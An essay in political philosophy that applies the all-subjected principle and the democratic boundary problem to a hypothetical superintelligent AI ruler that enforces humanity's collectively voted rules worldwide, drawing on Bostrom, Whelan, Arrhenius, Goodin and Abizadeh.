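# The all-subjected principle when a superintelligent ruler leaves no outside and no exit

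## A superintelligent ruler and the question of who counts

In democratic theory, the all-subjected principle holds that everyone subjected to a power's rules, and no one else, has a right to a say in making them. Philosophers developed it for states, which have borders, neighbours and, usually, residents who can leave. Its implications are less clear for a power that has no neighbours and that nobody can leave.

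Suppose humanity builds an AI system far more capable than any person or institution, and this system enforces binding rules on everyone on Earth. Humans make these rules collectively, for example by a worldwide vote, and nobody can move to a place where they don't apply. Such a system would be a superintelligent ruler. None exists, though some forecasters in late 2026 think AI of superhuman ability could arrive within a few years.

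The case joins two older ideas. The first is the singleton, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) defined in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy, and it controls the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A world dictatorship could be a singleton, and so could a democratic world republic or a friendly superintelligent machine, provided nothing else had the power to thwart the machine's plans. A singleton's inhabitants or their elected representatives could choose its goals for it. A superintelligent singleton might do little more than keep the peace in the background, so people might not notice it much.

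The other idea is that a superintelligence should do what humanity as a whole wants. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, gave the idea its best-known form. His machine would predict what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster" (quoted on LessWrong's page on *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*), and act only where those wishes cohere. This replaces voting with prediction, but it still requires a list of the people whose wishes count. Advocates of the proposal have had to ask whether the list should include infants, the dead, people who have never heard of AI, and other mammals. They usually answer that it should include every human now alive, partly because that group is simple to define. *Time to think about ASI constitutions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises a more basic objection, that it is a strong assumption that any mechanism could reduce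 the opinions of multitudes to a single "we".

If a superintelligent machine faithfully does what a group of people decides, that group rules, so deference to humans may not solve the problem of machine rule. Inoue (2026), in *Governance Forms in the Age of Superintelligence*, sorts possible futures by how many people rule and for whose benefit, following Aristotle. The paper classes the singleton as rule by one, either as a philosopher king that serves the common good or as a tyrant that does not. When the machine defers, however, there are as many rulers as there are people included in the decision. If the machine follows the majority of one billion registered voters and enforces the result on eight billion people, the other seven billion live under the voters' will, and the more reliably the machine obeys, the less chance they have of escaping it. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications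 for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, make a similar point about ordinary AI products. They argue that where the norms built into an AI coerce its users, the primary coercer is the person or organisation that chose the norms, and the AI is only the means.

### The boundary problem

Political theorists call the people entitled to take part in a collective decision its demos, and the question of who belongs to the demos the boundary problem. The theorist Robert Dahl complained in 1970 that the great philosophers of democracy had almost entirely neglected this problem. Arrhenius (2018), in *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*, gives the example of Joseph Schumpeter, who defined democracy as a competition for the people's vote without saying who the people are.

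The omission matters wherever people dispute who belongs to a group. Arrhenius gives the example of the Good Friday Agreement of 1998. Northern Ireland and the Irish Republic each held a referendum on it, while the citizens of Great Britain were represented only by their government. An old-style unionist would have preferred a vote of the whole United Kingdom, or perhaps of Northern Ireland alone. An Irish nationalist would have called either vote gerrymandering. Both could be sincere democrats, but a majority vote could not settle their dispute, because they disagreed about which group's majority should decide.

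In a 1983 article that set off much of the later debate, Frederick Whelan showed that the difficulty repeats itself. Before a group votes on a law, somebody has to decide who is in the group. If voting is the only legitimate way to settle public questions, that decision also requires a vote. But that vote needs voters too, so an earlier vote must pick them, and so on without end. Whelan described this as a regression "from which no procedural escape is possible" and concluded that democratic procedures cannot determine who the first voters are.

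Whelan was writing about ordinary political communities, but the same regress applies to a superintelligent ruler. An AI waiting for instructions from humanity cannot start by asking humanity who counts as a member. Somebody, presumably its builders, must give it an initial list of voters, and no vote by the people on that list can show that the list was right.

Arrhenius denies that the regress must end with everyone on the list, because nothing guarantees that the group will grow from one round to the next. A small electorate, asked who should vote, can name itself every time. Stopping at "everyone" therefore requires an argument, and Arrhenius thinks the problem calls for that argument rather than another vote. He treats who has a claim to a say as a question for theory, like the nature of well-being. Utilitarians hold that right actions maximise well-being, but none of them has proposed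 maximising it as a way to find out what it is. Lippert-Rasmussen and Bengtson (2021) are also optimistic. They distinguish the regress from two other complaints, that the concept of democracy does not determine who belongs to the demos and that the reasons for caring about democracy do not determine this either, and argue that all three can be answered.

This resolves the regress logically, since a right answer could exist without anyone having voted for it. But a practical difficulty remains, because people will disagree about the right answer, and someone's version has to go into the machine first. For states, some theorists who think the problem insoluble advise keeping the units that history has produced, arbitrary as they are, as the political philosopher David Miller describes in his chapter of Bowman's *Studies on the Democratic Boundary Problem* (2022). A ruler of the whole Earth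 would not have this fallback, because history has produced no global electorate to keep.

### Affected or subjected

Most answers to the question of who counts start from one of two principles, and Dahl gave early statements of both. In 1970 he wrote that everyone "affected by the decisions" of a government should have a part in its work. This is the all-affected principle. In 1989 he wrote that an association's demos should include every adult governed by its "binding collective decisions", which is the all-subjected principle. Both statements specify whom a democracy must include. Later writers usually read the principles more strictly, as also requiring a democracy to exclude anyone who does not qualify. *Who Should Decide?* (2024), a chapter critical of both principles, and Dietrich's *Who are the people?* (2023) both read them this way.

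The Barsebäck nuclear plant, on Sweden's south coast across the water from Copenhagen, shows how the all-affected and all-subjected principles differ. Swedish voters, through their parliament, controlled the choice of site, the safety rules and the eventual decision to close the plant. The Danes had almost no influence over these decisions, although, as Arrhenius notes, all of Copenhagen lies within 40 kilometres of the reactors. A serious accident would have harmed a family in Copenhagen at least as badly as one in Malmö, so the all-affected principle gives the Danish family a say. The all-subjected principle, on its usual reading, does not, because the Swedish law that permitted the plant gave no orders to people in Copenhagen and threatened them with no penalty. In other cases, only the all-subjected principle gives someone a say. For example, Sweden's seat-belt law binds a resident who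 never rides in a car, even though its wording doesn't affect them.

Miller argues that an order counts for more than a meltdown because having a stake in a decision does not, in general, entitle anyone to take part in making it. Job candidates care a great deal about the outcome and can demand fair consideration, but nobody thinks they should sit on the selection committee. Living under a government is different in his view, because its many enforced laws open some options in a person's life and close others. That exposes the person to domination, and a voice and a vote give some protection against it, though never complete protection.

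Arrhenius defends the all-affected principle by allowing the influence it gives people to vary. Influence can be a vote, a veto, or only a right to speak or put forward proposals, and its amount can depend on what a person has at stake. Robert Nozick had mocked the principle with the case of a woman whose choice of husband deeply affects her four suitors. On Arrhenius's version, the woman keeps a veto over her own marriage and the suitors may send flowers. He would treat subjection as one way of being affected, legally affected, and so make the all-subjected principle a special case of the all-affected principle. But this blurs two complaints that seem worth keeping separate. The Danish family can complain that the Swedes endangered them, whereas someone living under laws she had no part in making can complain that other people are giving her orders. A fairer or more careful decision might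 fully resolve the family's complaint without addressing hers.

The all-subjected principle also faces objections. *Who Should Decide?* points out that a person may keep an intruder out of her flat by force without first giving him a vote, and that a teacher may set an exam without polling the class. Dietrich imagines a colonial power that withholds independence from a colonised people but gives them all the vote. Everyone subjected now has a say, but the colonised people still have a justified complaint, because the political community was wrongly formed.

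Miller explains why the principle misses this. A full account of any deciding body has to settle its constituency (who takes part), its domain (where and to whom its decisions apply) and its scope (which matters it may decide). The all-subjected principle covers constituency and takes the other two as given. The superintelligent ruler's domain is the Earth by stipulation, so the principle can be applied to who votes. But giving everybody a vote under that ruler would not settle whether there should be a ruler with that domain at all.

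The word "subjected" can mean that a law claims to bind someone or that somebody stands ready to force them. Arguments about who should have a say can depend on which meaning is used. Arash Abizadeh, for example, uses the second to argue that a state's border controls give foreigners a claim to a say in them.

### Who should decide, in recent work on AI

Whose values an AI should follow is the subject of a recent literature on democratic alignment. Alignment is the work of making AI systems act on the right norms, and proponents of democratic alignment want the public, and not only experts in ethics, to determine those norms. Most of them would give this say to the people whom AI affects. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues 2026) goes through the stages of building a machine-learning system, from the decision to build it at all to the choice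 of training data and objectives, and identifies places where collective decisions could enter. Its "stakeholders" are all affected actors, which will often mean the public at large. The paper adds that some groups' preferences may deserve more weight than others at a given stage, and that the weights should themselves be settled democratically, for instance by a deliberative council with expert advisers. This proposal faces Whelan's regress, because someone has to decide who sits on the council.

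Steingrüber and Baum also describe democratic alignment as giving a say to those affected, directly or indirectly. But the justification they find most promising is that people should not be subjected to norms that they do not accept and that others have imposed through a machine. This justification does not quite cover everyone affected. Their example is an AI assistant that refuses to let its owner buy meat. A cattle farmer who sells less beef because of such assistants is affected, perhaps badly, but the assistant does not stop her from doing anything. An argument from coercion supports giving the shopper a say, while the farmer's claim needs a different justification. The paper does not make this distinction, which may do little harm for a shopping assistant but matters more for a machine that enforces law.

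Steingrüber and Baum argue that whether the assistant coerces anyone depends on whether the owner can readily use another AI or go to the shop without one. If the assistant became the standard way of shopping, in law or in practice, its refusals could be coercive. One remedy they consider is to keep several differently aligned AIs available for every purpose, but this is impossible under a superintelligent ruler.

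### Worldwide reach, no outside, no exit

It does so by combining three features that are easy to confuse. The ruler enforces its rules worldwide instead of within one territory. It has no outside, meaning that no person, place or rival power is beyond its enforcement. And it allows no exit, so nobody under it can move beyond its reach.

| Case | Enforcement worldwide | Something outside | People can leave |
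| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A state with open borders | No | Yes | Yes |
| A state that forbids emigration | No | Yes | No |
| A world state, with one island that neither its officers nor its subjects can reach | Yes, but for the island | Yes | No |
| A world government on Earth, with independent space colonies that accept migrants | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A superintelligent ruler | Yes | No | No |

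The space colonies are Bostrom's example, though the open door to migrants is added here. He uses them to show that a government of the whole Earth need not be a singleton. A state can also pass laws for the whole world without being able to enforce them everywhere. Many states already make terrorism or drug trafficking a crime wherever it happens, yet they remain surrounded by other states. In the last two columns, a power with no outside also allows no exit, because there is nowhere to go. The reverse does not hold, since the island allows no exit but does have an outside.

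Bostrom's list of what limits the damage when a single state goes bad shows why the difference matters. Some of its people may emigrate, other states may overtake or invade it, their technology may filter in, and their success may inspire reformers. Only emigration needs an exit. The rest need an outside, and a bad singleton would have neither an exit nor an outside. In the world state with its island, people can't emigrate, and no one can invade if the water stops traffic both ways. But if radio signals get across, people in the world state can still hear how others live.

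## What it means to be subjected to a ruler

Everyone on Earth lives under the superintelligent ruler, but whether the all-subjected principle gives everyone a vote on every rule depends on what subjection is, and theorists disagree about that. A person might be subjected because the ruler's rules bind her, because she lives under an authority that people generally recognise, or because the ruler could use force on her. In an ordinary state most residents are subjected in all three ways. Under an AI ruler a person could be subjected in one way but not another, and on some definitions far fewer people are subjected to a particular rule than to the ruler.

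### Rules, authority and force

Robert Goodin and Gustaf Arrhenius, in a chapter of Bowman's collection, begin with the idea that you are subject to a law if you would be liable to prosecution for breaking it. "Liable" means legally answerable, however small the chance of being caught. Some laws, such as the law on making a will, grant powers instead of imposing duties, so Goodin and Arrhenius widen the definition to cover anyone to whom a court could apply the law. The law doesn't have to carry a penalty. Sweden forbids jaywalking and Singapore forbids carrying durians on buses, but neither rule carries a fine.

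Under the AI ruler, this definition would count nearly every competent adult, since at least some worldwide rules would apply to each of them. But it can exclude people who have no legal duties. In 1830 the English journalist William Cobbett defended denying the vote to people certified insane by arguing that the law "demands no duty at their hands". On this definition, the ruler could confine such a person by force for her whole life without owing her a say.

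In *The Boundaries of Democracy*, Beckman (2023) bases subjection on authority instead. He asks whether a body claims a right to other people's compliance, and whether it is a de facto authority, which for a legal system requires widespread recognition. The claim needs neither moral justification nor the backing of force. Terrorists who announce a bomb give the public good reasons to act, but they don't bind anyone. A stamp club binds its members when it decides to meet only on Tuesdays, although it can hardly punish them. If local thugs force the chairman to hold the meetings on Tuesdays, members have the same practical reason to turn up, but the club has made no decision for them to comply with.

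On Beckman's account, if people around the world generally accept that they ought to follow the ruler's rules, perhaps because the rules come from a worldwide vote, then everyone whose conduct the ruler claims to regulate is its subject, including the minority who reject the ruler. Beckman thinks a state's authority now stops at its borders because its legal institutions can't settle which claims on people outside those borders are valid and exclusive. A single worldwide ruler would face no competing claims, so this limit would disappear.

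But if people stop recognizing the ruler's authority and it keeps order by force alone, it is no longer a de facto authority, and the principle gives nobody a vote. Beckman accepts something close to this, since he lists the decisions of tyrannical political entities among those the principle does not seem to cover. Yet he rejects a rival version, which counts only people who are morally obliged to obey, partly because it denies people a claim to inclusion where injustice makes them need it most. His own version seems open to the same objection. He could reply that people under a tyranny are entitled to be rid of it, and that a vote within it is the wrong remedy. That reply is weaker if they can neither remove the ruler nor leave.

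### Coercive acts and coercive threats

Defining subjection by force avoids this result. Abizadeh (2008) needed such a definition in *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion* to show that a state's border controls subject even foreigners who never go near the border. His appendix distinguishes being subject to coercion from actually being coerced. The state coerces a would-be murderer if its force or threats help stop him from killing. But everyone else is subject to the same coercion, including people who would never kill and a murderer the police tried and failed to stop. Abizadeh holds that being subject to coercion is enough to give a person a claim to justification.

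He divides coercion into acts and threats. A coercive act removes an option directly, as a prison wall does. A standing authorisation of force also counts as a coercive act if the state's agents are able to use the force and its normal effect would be to prevent or compel some behaviour. (David Miller denies that merely preventing someone from doing something is coercion.) Coercion doesn't depend on the person's wishes, so a prisoner who enjoys prison is still subject to it, and so is one who breaks the locks and beats back the guards.

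A coercive threat depends on communication and belief. Abizadeh holds that P's threat subjects Q to coercion only if:

1. P communicates to Q an intention to bring about outcome X if Q does action A.
2. Q believes that doing A and suffering X would be worse for her than avoiding both, so that X gives her a reason not to do A.
3. P makes the threat because P believes that X gives Q such a reason.
4. Q believes that P can bring about X and intends to do so if she does A.

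The threat actually coerces her only if two further conditions hold:

5. Q does not do A.
6. Part of her reason for not doing A is to avoid X.

These conditions are necessary but not sufficient. A friend who says she'll stop inviting you to dinner if you keep arriving late could meet the first four, and few people would call that coercion. So Abizadeh also requires that the threat invade Q's autonomy. He then proposes that, when the other conditions hold, a threat is coercive if X involves physical force against Q. His example is a happy slave whose enlightened master gives her plenty of worthwhile options. She has no wish to leave him, but he would punish her physically if she tried. The threat still invades her independence, which in the philosopher Joseph Raz's account of autonomy means not being subjected to another's will through coercion or manipulation.

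In the main text of the appendix, physical force makes a threat coercive only if the threat already invades autonomy, so the presence of force can't prove that it does. A formal version in a footnote drops that requirement. The inference from force to an invasion of autonomy then works, but the claim that threats of force are always coercive needs a separate defence. Abizadeh argues that such threats interfere with a person's pursuit of her own ends by using her body for purposes that aren't hers.

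That defence fits beatings and prison well. An AI ruler might instead freeze people's bank accounts or cut off their electricity, which needn't involve touching anyone's body. Abizadeh says he would also count a threat as coercive if the penalty left Q without an adequate range of valuable options, or removed an option fundamental to her personal projects. Permanently losing electricity could easily qualify, but a small fine would not unless it was backed by force.

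Abizadeh applies all this to four groups of Mexicans and Zambians facing the US border.

| Group | Conditions for a threat that the group meets | Actually coerced? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US agents physically stop them | Not specified, since force stops them | Yes, by force |
| They stay away for fear of legal penalties | 1 to 6 | Yes, by the threat |
| They cross illegally | 1 to 4 | No |
| They never intended to go | 1 to 5 | No |

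In his view all four groups are subject to coercion, through the threat of penalties and through the authorisation of force. The authorisation matters more than the table suggests, because it also covers people who, strictly speaking, are not under a coercive threat. A Zambian farmer who has never heard of US border law has received no threat and has no beliefs about one. A protester who would rather speak and go to prison than stay silent and free doesn't regard the penalised option as worse, so her case doesn't meet condition 2. Both are still subject to coercive acts, because an authorisation to use force on them doesn't depend on what they know or prefer.

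The same reasoning covers people who have never heard of AI or who think the ruler is a hoax. If the ruler has the authority and ability to use force on anyone alive, everyone alive is subject to its coercion.

### How a law's wording picks out its subjects

A person can be subject to the ruler without being subject to every one of its rules. If the principle gives people a say rule by rule, each rule needs its own list of subjects. Goodin and Arrhenius identify two kinds of limit on that list: limits of jurisdiction, which depend on whom the lawmaker claims power over, and conditions in the content, which depend on whom the law's terms pick out. The US conscription law of 1917 required men aged 21 to 30 to register, which is a condition in its content, and implicitly covered only US residents, which is a limit of jurisdiction. Some laws, such as the USA PATRIOT Act's ban on material support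 for terrorists, have no limit of jurisdiction.

Either kind of limit can be read narrowly or widely. On the narrow reading, only people who meet the condition have a duty. On the wide reading, everyone has a conditional duty, and people who don't meet the condition satisfy it without doing anything. In deontic logic, the logic of obligation, the narrow reading is written *y* → *O*(*a*) and the wide reading *O*(*y* → *a*), where *y* is the condition, *a* is the required action and *O* means "it is obligatory that".

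The difference can decide who votes. A wide reading of limits of jurisdiction makes a Norwegian woman subject to the 1917 law, which she obeys by not being a male US resident of the right age. Earlier writers thought this absurd and chose the narrow reading. But if conditions in the content are also read narrowly, a Swede who never drives is not subject to the law requiring drivers to wear seat belts, and she loses a vote she now has.

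Reading jurisdiction narrowly and content widely, which Goodin and Arrhenius call mixed scope, gives the closest match to existing electorates. They also see a circularity in choosing this reading for that reason. Supporters often recommend the all-subjected principle because it fits existing practice better than the all-affected principle does, so they can't also use existing practice to decide what "subjected" means.

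The group of people subject to a law can also change over time. A US relief law of 2020 made payments to people who had filed a tax return for 2019, so nobody could join the list later, but most laws gain new subjects as people come to meet their conditions. An American man of 17 doesn't yet have to register for the draft, but he almost certainly will within a year. Nobody can receive aid under a disaster-relief law until the president declares a disaster, yet it would be odd to conclude that nobody should vote on that law.

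Anyone who reads the content narrowly has to say how soon, and with what probability, a law must reach a person for her to count as its subject. Requiring that it reach her immediately and with certainty would take the vote from many people who have it now, while requiring only that it reach her sooner or later, with some likelihood, would give the vote to many who don't. Goodin and Arrhenius suggest that subjection may come in degrees, depending on how many steps separate a person from the law and whether she would have to choose to take them. A 17-year-old only has to wait to fall under a law for adults, while someone who doesn't make sausages would have to take up the trade to fall under a law for sausage makers.

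### Who votes on a rule about data centres?

Suppose the ruler's human voters are considering the rule "whoever runs a large data centre must register it", and a few thousand people and firms run one. If Sweden were passing this law for its own territory, a narrow reading of jurisdiction would limit the electorate to about ten million people, even if everyone in Sweden counted as a subject. A worldwide ruler's jurisdiction excludes nobody, so only the conditions in the rule, such as running a large data centre, and the time at which people must meet them can make the electorate smaller than the population of the Earth.

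| How the rule is read | Its subjects |
| --- | --- |
| Narrow content, counting only people it applies to now | A few thousand operators |
| Narrow content, counting people it will probably apply to soon | The operators, plus those with funded plans to build |
| Narrow content, counting anyone it might ever apply to | Nearly everyone |
| Wide content | All eight billion people |

The largest of these electorates is more than a million times the size of the smallest, though the required conduct is the same in each row. Small changes in wording can also change the size of the electorate. "No one may run an unregistered large data centre" forbids the same thing as the original rule but is addressed to everyone. If only the people whom a rule addresses may vote on it, whoever drafts the rule chooses the voters. The drafter might be one of the ruler's builders or the AI itself. Whelan's regress,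 in which voters must be chosen before a vote can be held, then arises again for every rule.

Abizadeh's conditions depend less on grammar. If the ruler announces that it will imprison anyone who runs an unregistered data centre, a retired teacher with no interest in computing is in the same position as the foreigners who never intended to cross the US border. The threat plays no part in her decisions, but on this account she is subject to it, as is everyone else in the world.

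Goodin and Arrhenius give a good practical argument for the larger electorate. Under narrow content conditions, only sausage makers could vote on Bavarian sausage laws, and only polluters could vote on pollution. A few thousand data-centre operators would likewise write their own regulations. But the wide reading includes everyone else because they might someday run a data centre themselves. That is an odd reason to give a vote to a woman whose actual complaint is that a data centre affects her through her town's water.

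Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, conclude that even the best account of being subject to the law has serious difficulties. They think Arrhenius's proposal to treat subjection as one way of being affected might best resolve them. Another reason for the proposal, from their earlier chapter, is that governments can go to war, leave treaties and declare emergencies without passing a law, and people should presumably have democratic control over those decisions too. Similarly, an AI ruler might flood thousands of homes by damming a river without giving anyone an order.

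The wide reading also gives bad results in some cases. Iran requires women to dress modestly in public, and Saudi Arabia used to forbid them to drive. On the wide reading, both laws impose a conditional duty on everyone, so men get a vote on them. Goodin and Arrhenius find the narrow reading more natural here. It implies that only women should vote on such laws, which some people would welcome. The wide reading would become more dangerous as the electorate grew. If eight billion people may vote on a rule that in practice restricts ten thousand, the ten thousand can hardly affect the result.

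Voting on a whole legal system instead of on single laws would avoid drawing up a new list each time. Miller has suggested giving a vote to people subject to a significant proportion of a state's laws. Goodin and Arrhenius object that laws can't be counted in any useful way, because a legislature can put the same duties into one long act or twenty short ones. A few laws with severe penalties may also matter more to someone than hundreds of trivial ones, and weighing laws by how much they matter brings back the idea of being affected. These objections are serious for a state that has to distinguish residents from tourists, but less so for a ruler with one worldwide code, since nearly everyone would pass any reasonable threshold. They could then vote on the data-centre rule as part of the code, though the ten thousand would still be outvoted.

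### Borrowed laws and a shared enforcer

In *Is the All-Subjected Principle Extensionally Adequate?*, Andrić (2020) argues that the principle gives wrong answers whether subjection means being legally bound or being exposed to coercion. He first defends it against the objection that it includes too many people. If a state makes a law for everyone in the world, he says, then everyone should have a say in it, and a state that dislikes this can stop making such laws. This argument supports giving all eight billion people a vote on the ruler's worldwide rules.

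His own objection concerns borrowed laws. In his example, Bureaucracia has a detailed traffic code. The people of Lazyland admire it and are too lazy to write their own, so they pass a law making it valid in Lazyland too. Bureaucracia then considers a speed limit, which the Lazylanders oppose. The limit would legally bind them, so the principle gives them a vote in Bureaucracia. Andrić thinks this is plainly wrong, because the Bureaucracians are governing themselves and the Lazylanders chose to copy them. Similarly, a man who decides to copy everything another man buys doesn't get a say in what the other man buys.

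This case doesn't count against the coercion version, because Bureaucracia's police don't operate in Lazyland. So Andrić adds an agreement under which those police patrol Lazyland's highways and fine speeding drivers. Bureaucracia now exposes the Lazylanders to coercion under its traffic code, but he still thinks they shouldn't have a vote on that code. If they dislike the arrangement, they can repeal their own law and cancel the agreement.

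A modified principle would count only people who are normally subject to a state's decisions. It gets both cases right, but Andrić rejects it because it fails in another. If Bureaucracia imposed its code on Lazyland uninvited, the Lazylanders would have a strong claim to a say, but the modified principle would deny them one because they aren't normally subject to Bureaucracia's decisions.

These examples do little to weaken the claim that everyone should vote on the ruler's worldwide rules, because there is no other people to borrow those rules from. They matter more for local rules. The version of the principle that Andrić attacks gives a vote to anyone exposed to coercion by the state that implements a decision. If one AI system enforced every local decision on Earth, this version, taken literally, would give a woman in Lima a vote on parking in a Norwegian village, because the system that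 tows cars there could also use force on her.

Andrić considers a more charitable reading, on which a state implements only the decisions it made itself. But the village made the parking rule, not the AI, so if this reading is applied strictly, even the villagers would have no vote. A better test would be whether the ruler stands ready to use force on a person *under this particular rule*. That would include the villagers and their visitors and leave out the woman in Lima, unless a conditional threat against anyone who might someday park there is enough to include her.

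### The dispute over the principle's scope

Abizadeh also has to deal with conditional threats of that kind. A reader of his 2008 article worried that, on his definition, Nigeria's law against homosexuality coerces an American who has no interest in visiting, since it threatens to punish him if he goes to Nigeria and has gay sex there. The American would then have a claim to a say in Nigerian law. Abizadeh replies that the objection merges two actions, crossing a border and having sex, which different laws govern. Nigeria's criminal law isn't addressed to people outside Nigeria. The laws that are addressed to outsiders include border laws, which forbid them to enter, and the few laws that claim jurisdiction abroad, such as the US Helms-Burton Act of 1996, which threatened foreign companies that traded with Cuba.

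In a later article in *Analysis* on the logical structure of coercive laws, Abizadeh defended this position by reading the jurisdictional limits of domestic laws narrowly. On that reading, foreigners have no duty under such laws, not even a conditional one, so he can argue that they should have a say over borders without having a say over everything else.

In *The Proper Scope of the All-Subjected Principle*, Akira Inoue (2024) also defends the argument about borders but finds the narrow reading an implausible way to save it. Inoue appeals to an idea of minimum autonomy and proposes two conditions, either of which is enough for a right to vote. One corresponds to the narrow reading and the other to a qualified wide reading.

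A ruler of the whole Earth has no foreigners, so Abizadeh's narrow reading of jurisdiction would exclude nobody. But his argument about separate actions could still exclude some people, because building a data centre and failing to register it are also two actions. If Nigerian law doesn't threaten the American until he enters Nigeria, perhaps the registration rule doesn't threaten the retired teacher until she builds a data centre. Abizadeh could answer that the teacher already lives within the ruler's jurisdiction, whereas the American is outside Nigeria's. It still isn't obvious why a conditional threat should apply to someone who stays out of an industry but not to someone who stays out of a country.

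A better test might be minimum autonomy, under which a conditional duty counts as subjection only when it affects a freedom that everyone needs to run their own life. The rule "whoever leaves their home district must carry a tracker" would then subject all eight billion people, including those who never travel. The data-centre rule might subject only data-centre operators. This seems more sensible than letting a rule's wording determine who can vote, but people disagree about which freedoms everyone needs, and someone would have to decide that before the voting could start.

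## Abizadeh's argument that the demos has no fixed boundary

Abizadeh's definition of coercion is part of an argument about immigration. States generally treat border policy as their own citizens' business, and many philosophers have defended this on the democratic ground that a people that governs itself must be able to decide who joins it. Abizadeh argues that a consistent democrat can't accept this. He addresses only what follows for people who already believe in democracy, and doesn't try to show that democracy is good.

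The argument runs as follows:

1. Whoever exercises coercive political power owes a democratic justification to everyone over whom they exercise it.
2. A state's border regime exercises coercive power over outsiders as well as members.
3. So the state owes outsiders, as well as members, a democratic justification of its border regime.

Abizadeh's conclusion concerns who controls a border, because a democratic justification requires giving people a say in the decision. It does not settle whether the border should be open. Citizens and foreigners might decide together to close it, or to let the citizens alone control it. Abizadeh also distinguishes control of a border from its existence. Ontario and Manitoba have a border, but people cross it freely, and the two provinces set that policy jointly through federal institutions.

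### Raz's conditions of autonomy

The first premise needs a reason why coercion should give anyone a claim to a say. Abizadeh finds it in personal autonomy, which he assumes is the core value of both liberalism and democracy. In Joseph Raz's account, which he follows, autonomous people control their own destiny to some degree, and this takes three things:

- the mental capacities to form personal projects and pursue them
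- an adequate range of valuable options
- independence from another person's will

Coercion only sometimes harms a person's mental capacities. It always removes an option, but nobody needs every option, so the loss matters for autonomy only if the remaining options are inadequate. Coercion always invades independence, however, because it subjects one person to another's will. A traveller loses the same option whether a rockfall or a soldier closes a mountain road, but only the soldier invades her independence.

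Abizadeh concludes that coercive practices must either end or be justified in a way consistent with the autonomy of the people subject to them. Following the philosopher Michael Blake, he calls this the autonomy principle. Ending all coercion would be self-defeating, since people may need coercive institutions to secure the three conditions.

It is not obvious how a vote helps. If coercion always invades a person's independence, it presumably still does so after she has voted on the law, since the police can still drag her away. In *Democratic Legitimacy and State Coercion*, Abizadeh (2010) makes the weaker claim that laws backed by force "presumptively" invade autonomy. This leaves room for the view that a law overcomes the presumption if the people subject to it have justified it democratically to one another. In the same article, Abizadeh separates the first premise, that people subject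 to laws have a right to help make them, from its foundation. Someone can accept the premise without believing that coercion or autonomy is the reason for it, but would then need another reason.

### Just laws from an enlightened autocrat

Abizadeh says that liberals and democrats both accept the autonomy principle but require different kinds of justification. For liberals, the justification can be hypothetical. A law must be justifiable to each person, given their interests and their status as free and equal, and a philosopher could work out alone whether it is. Democrats require actual justification, which means people must have the opportunity to take part in the political process on terms consistent with their freedom and equality. Abizadeh doesn't say whether they should do this directly or through representatives, but he rules out simple majority voting in which a permanent majority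 imposes laws on a permanent minority without giving reasons.

It follows that laws can be perfectly just and still lack democratic legitimacy if an enlightened autocrat issued them. Abizadeh wasn't writing about machines, but the point applies to them too. Suppose an AI wrote the world's laws itself, understood each person's interests better than they did, and weighed those interests impartially. Its laws might pass every liberal test, but nobody would have taken part in making them. Yudkowsky's proposal, in which a machine predicts what people would want if they knew more, also looks closer to hypothetical justification than to actual participation.

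A superintelligent ruler that takes its rules from a vote isn't an autocrat toward the voters. But anyone without a vote is in much the same position as an autocrat's subject, however kind the voters are.

How much this matters depends on why autonomy requires self-government, and Abizadeh leaves two answers open. One is that people need political power to protect their autonomy from encroachment. The other is that coercion is consistent with autonomy only if people can see themselves as authors of the laws they live under. A benevolent AI would greatly weaken the first answer, because if everyone could be certain that the ruler would never encroach on their autonomy, they would hardly need a vote to protect it. It would not affect the second, because treating people well doesn't make them authors of the laws.

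Miglino (2021), in *A Proposed Solution to the Democratic Boundary Problem*, gives an example that supports the second answer. A constitutional monarchy guarantees its people a wide range of options in every important part of life, and a court stops the monarch from removing any of them. But the monarch chose the options in the first place. In Miglino's view, the people are not autonomous, because someone else decided which lives they could choose from. This is plausible but won't convince everybody. Parents and teachers also deliberately decide which options children have, and most people don't conclude that the children can never become autonomous adults.

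### Why the demos is unbounded in principle

A defender of border control could read "everyone" in the first premise as "every citizen". Abizadeh acknowledges that his argument depends on reading it as "every person", a tacit premise he calls the unbounded demos thesis. Under this thesis, "the demos" in a theory of legitimacy means all persons, rather than a group that must by definition leave some people out. A person must still be subject to a power before she can claim a say in its use.

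Many theorists think a demos must have a boundary. Frederick Whelan wrote that democracy requires people to "be divided into peoples", and Michael Walzer treated control over admission as central to self-determination. Abizadeh replies that appealing to self-determination assumes we already know who the "self" is, which is the question in dispute. He then argues, for two reasons, that the idea of an inherently bounded demos is incoherent.

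The first comes from Whelan's regress, in which every vote needs an earlier vote to choose its voters. On the bounded view, political power is legitimate only if it follows the people's will. But deciding who the people are is also an exercise of political power, and that decision can't follow the will of a people it has yet to define. The bounded view has to treat the decision as legitimate anyway.

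The other reason is what Abizadeh calls the externality problem. Drawing a boundary around the citizens exercises power over both insiders and outsiders, while denying the outsiders a vote. So if a theory requires people in power to justify themselves to everyone under that power, and also requires the demos to exclude someone, no one can meet both requirements.

Abizadeh thinks both problems come from imagining a people that exists before politics and has a will for politics to carry out. In his 2012 article *On the Demos and Its Kin*, he argues that this picture leads democrats toward cultural nationalism, because they need a people that already exists, and then toward ethnic nationalism, because culture can't supply fixed boundaries without politics either. He instead starts with the exercise of power and holds that the people subject to it should justify its use to one another.

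The externality problem seems more serious than the regress. A defender of bounded peoples can answer the regress as Arrhenius does, with an argument instead of another vote. Abizadeh has to do the same, since no vote chose "everyone" as the demos either. The externality problem is harder to avoid where guards enforce the boundary. But refusing someone citizenship is less clearly coercive in itself. A country that lets a Norwegian dentist come and go freely but won't make her a citizen doesn't obviously force her to do anything.

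Rodin (2025), in *Does Democratic Legitimacy Have a Boundary Problem?*, draws on Bernard Williams's political realism to make a different objection. Rodin argues that Abizadeh's view makes legitimacy an undesirably open-ended question, and that a state need only settle it with its own citizens. This is simpler for an existing state, which already has a list of citizens, than for a new worldwide ruler. If the ruler's first list left out a billion people, consulting only the people on it would not reveal the omission.

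### A standard of criticism

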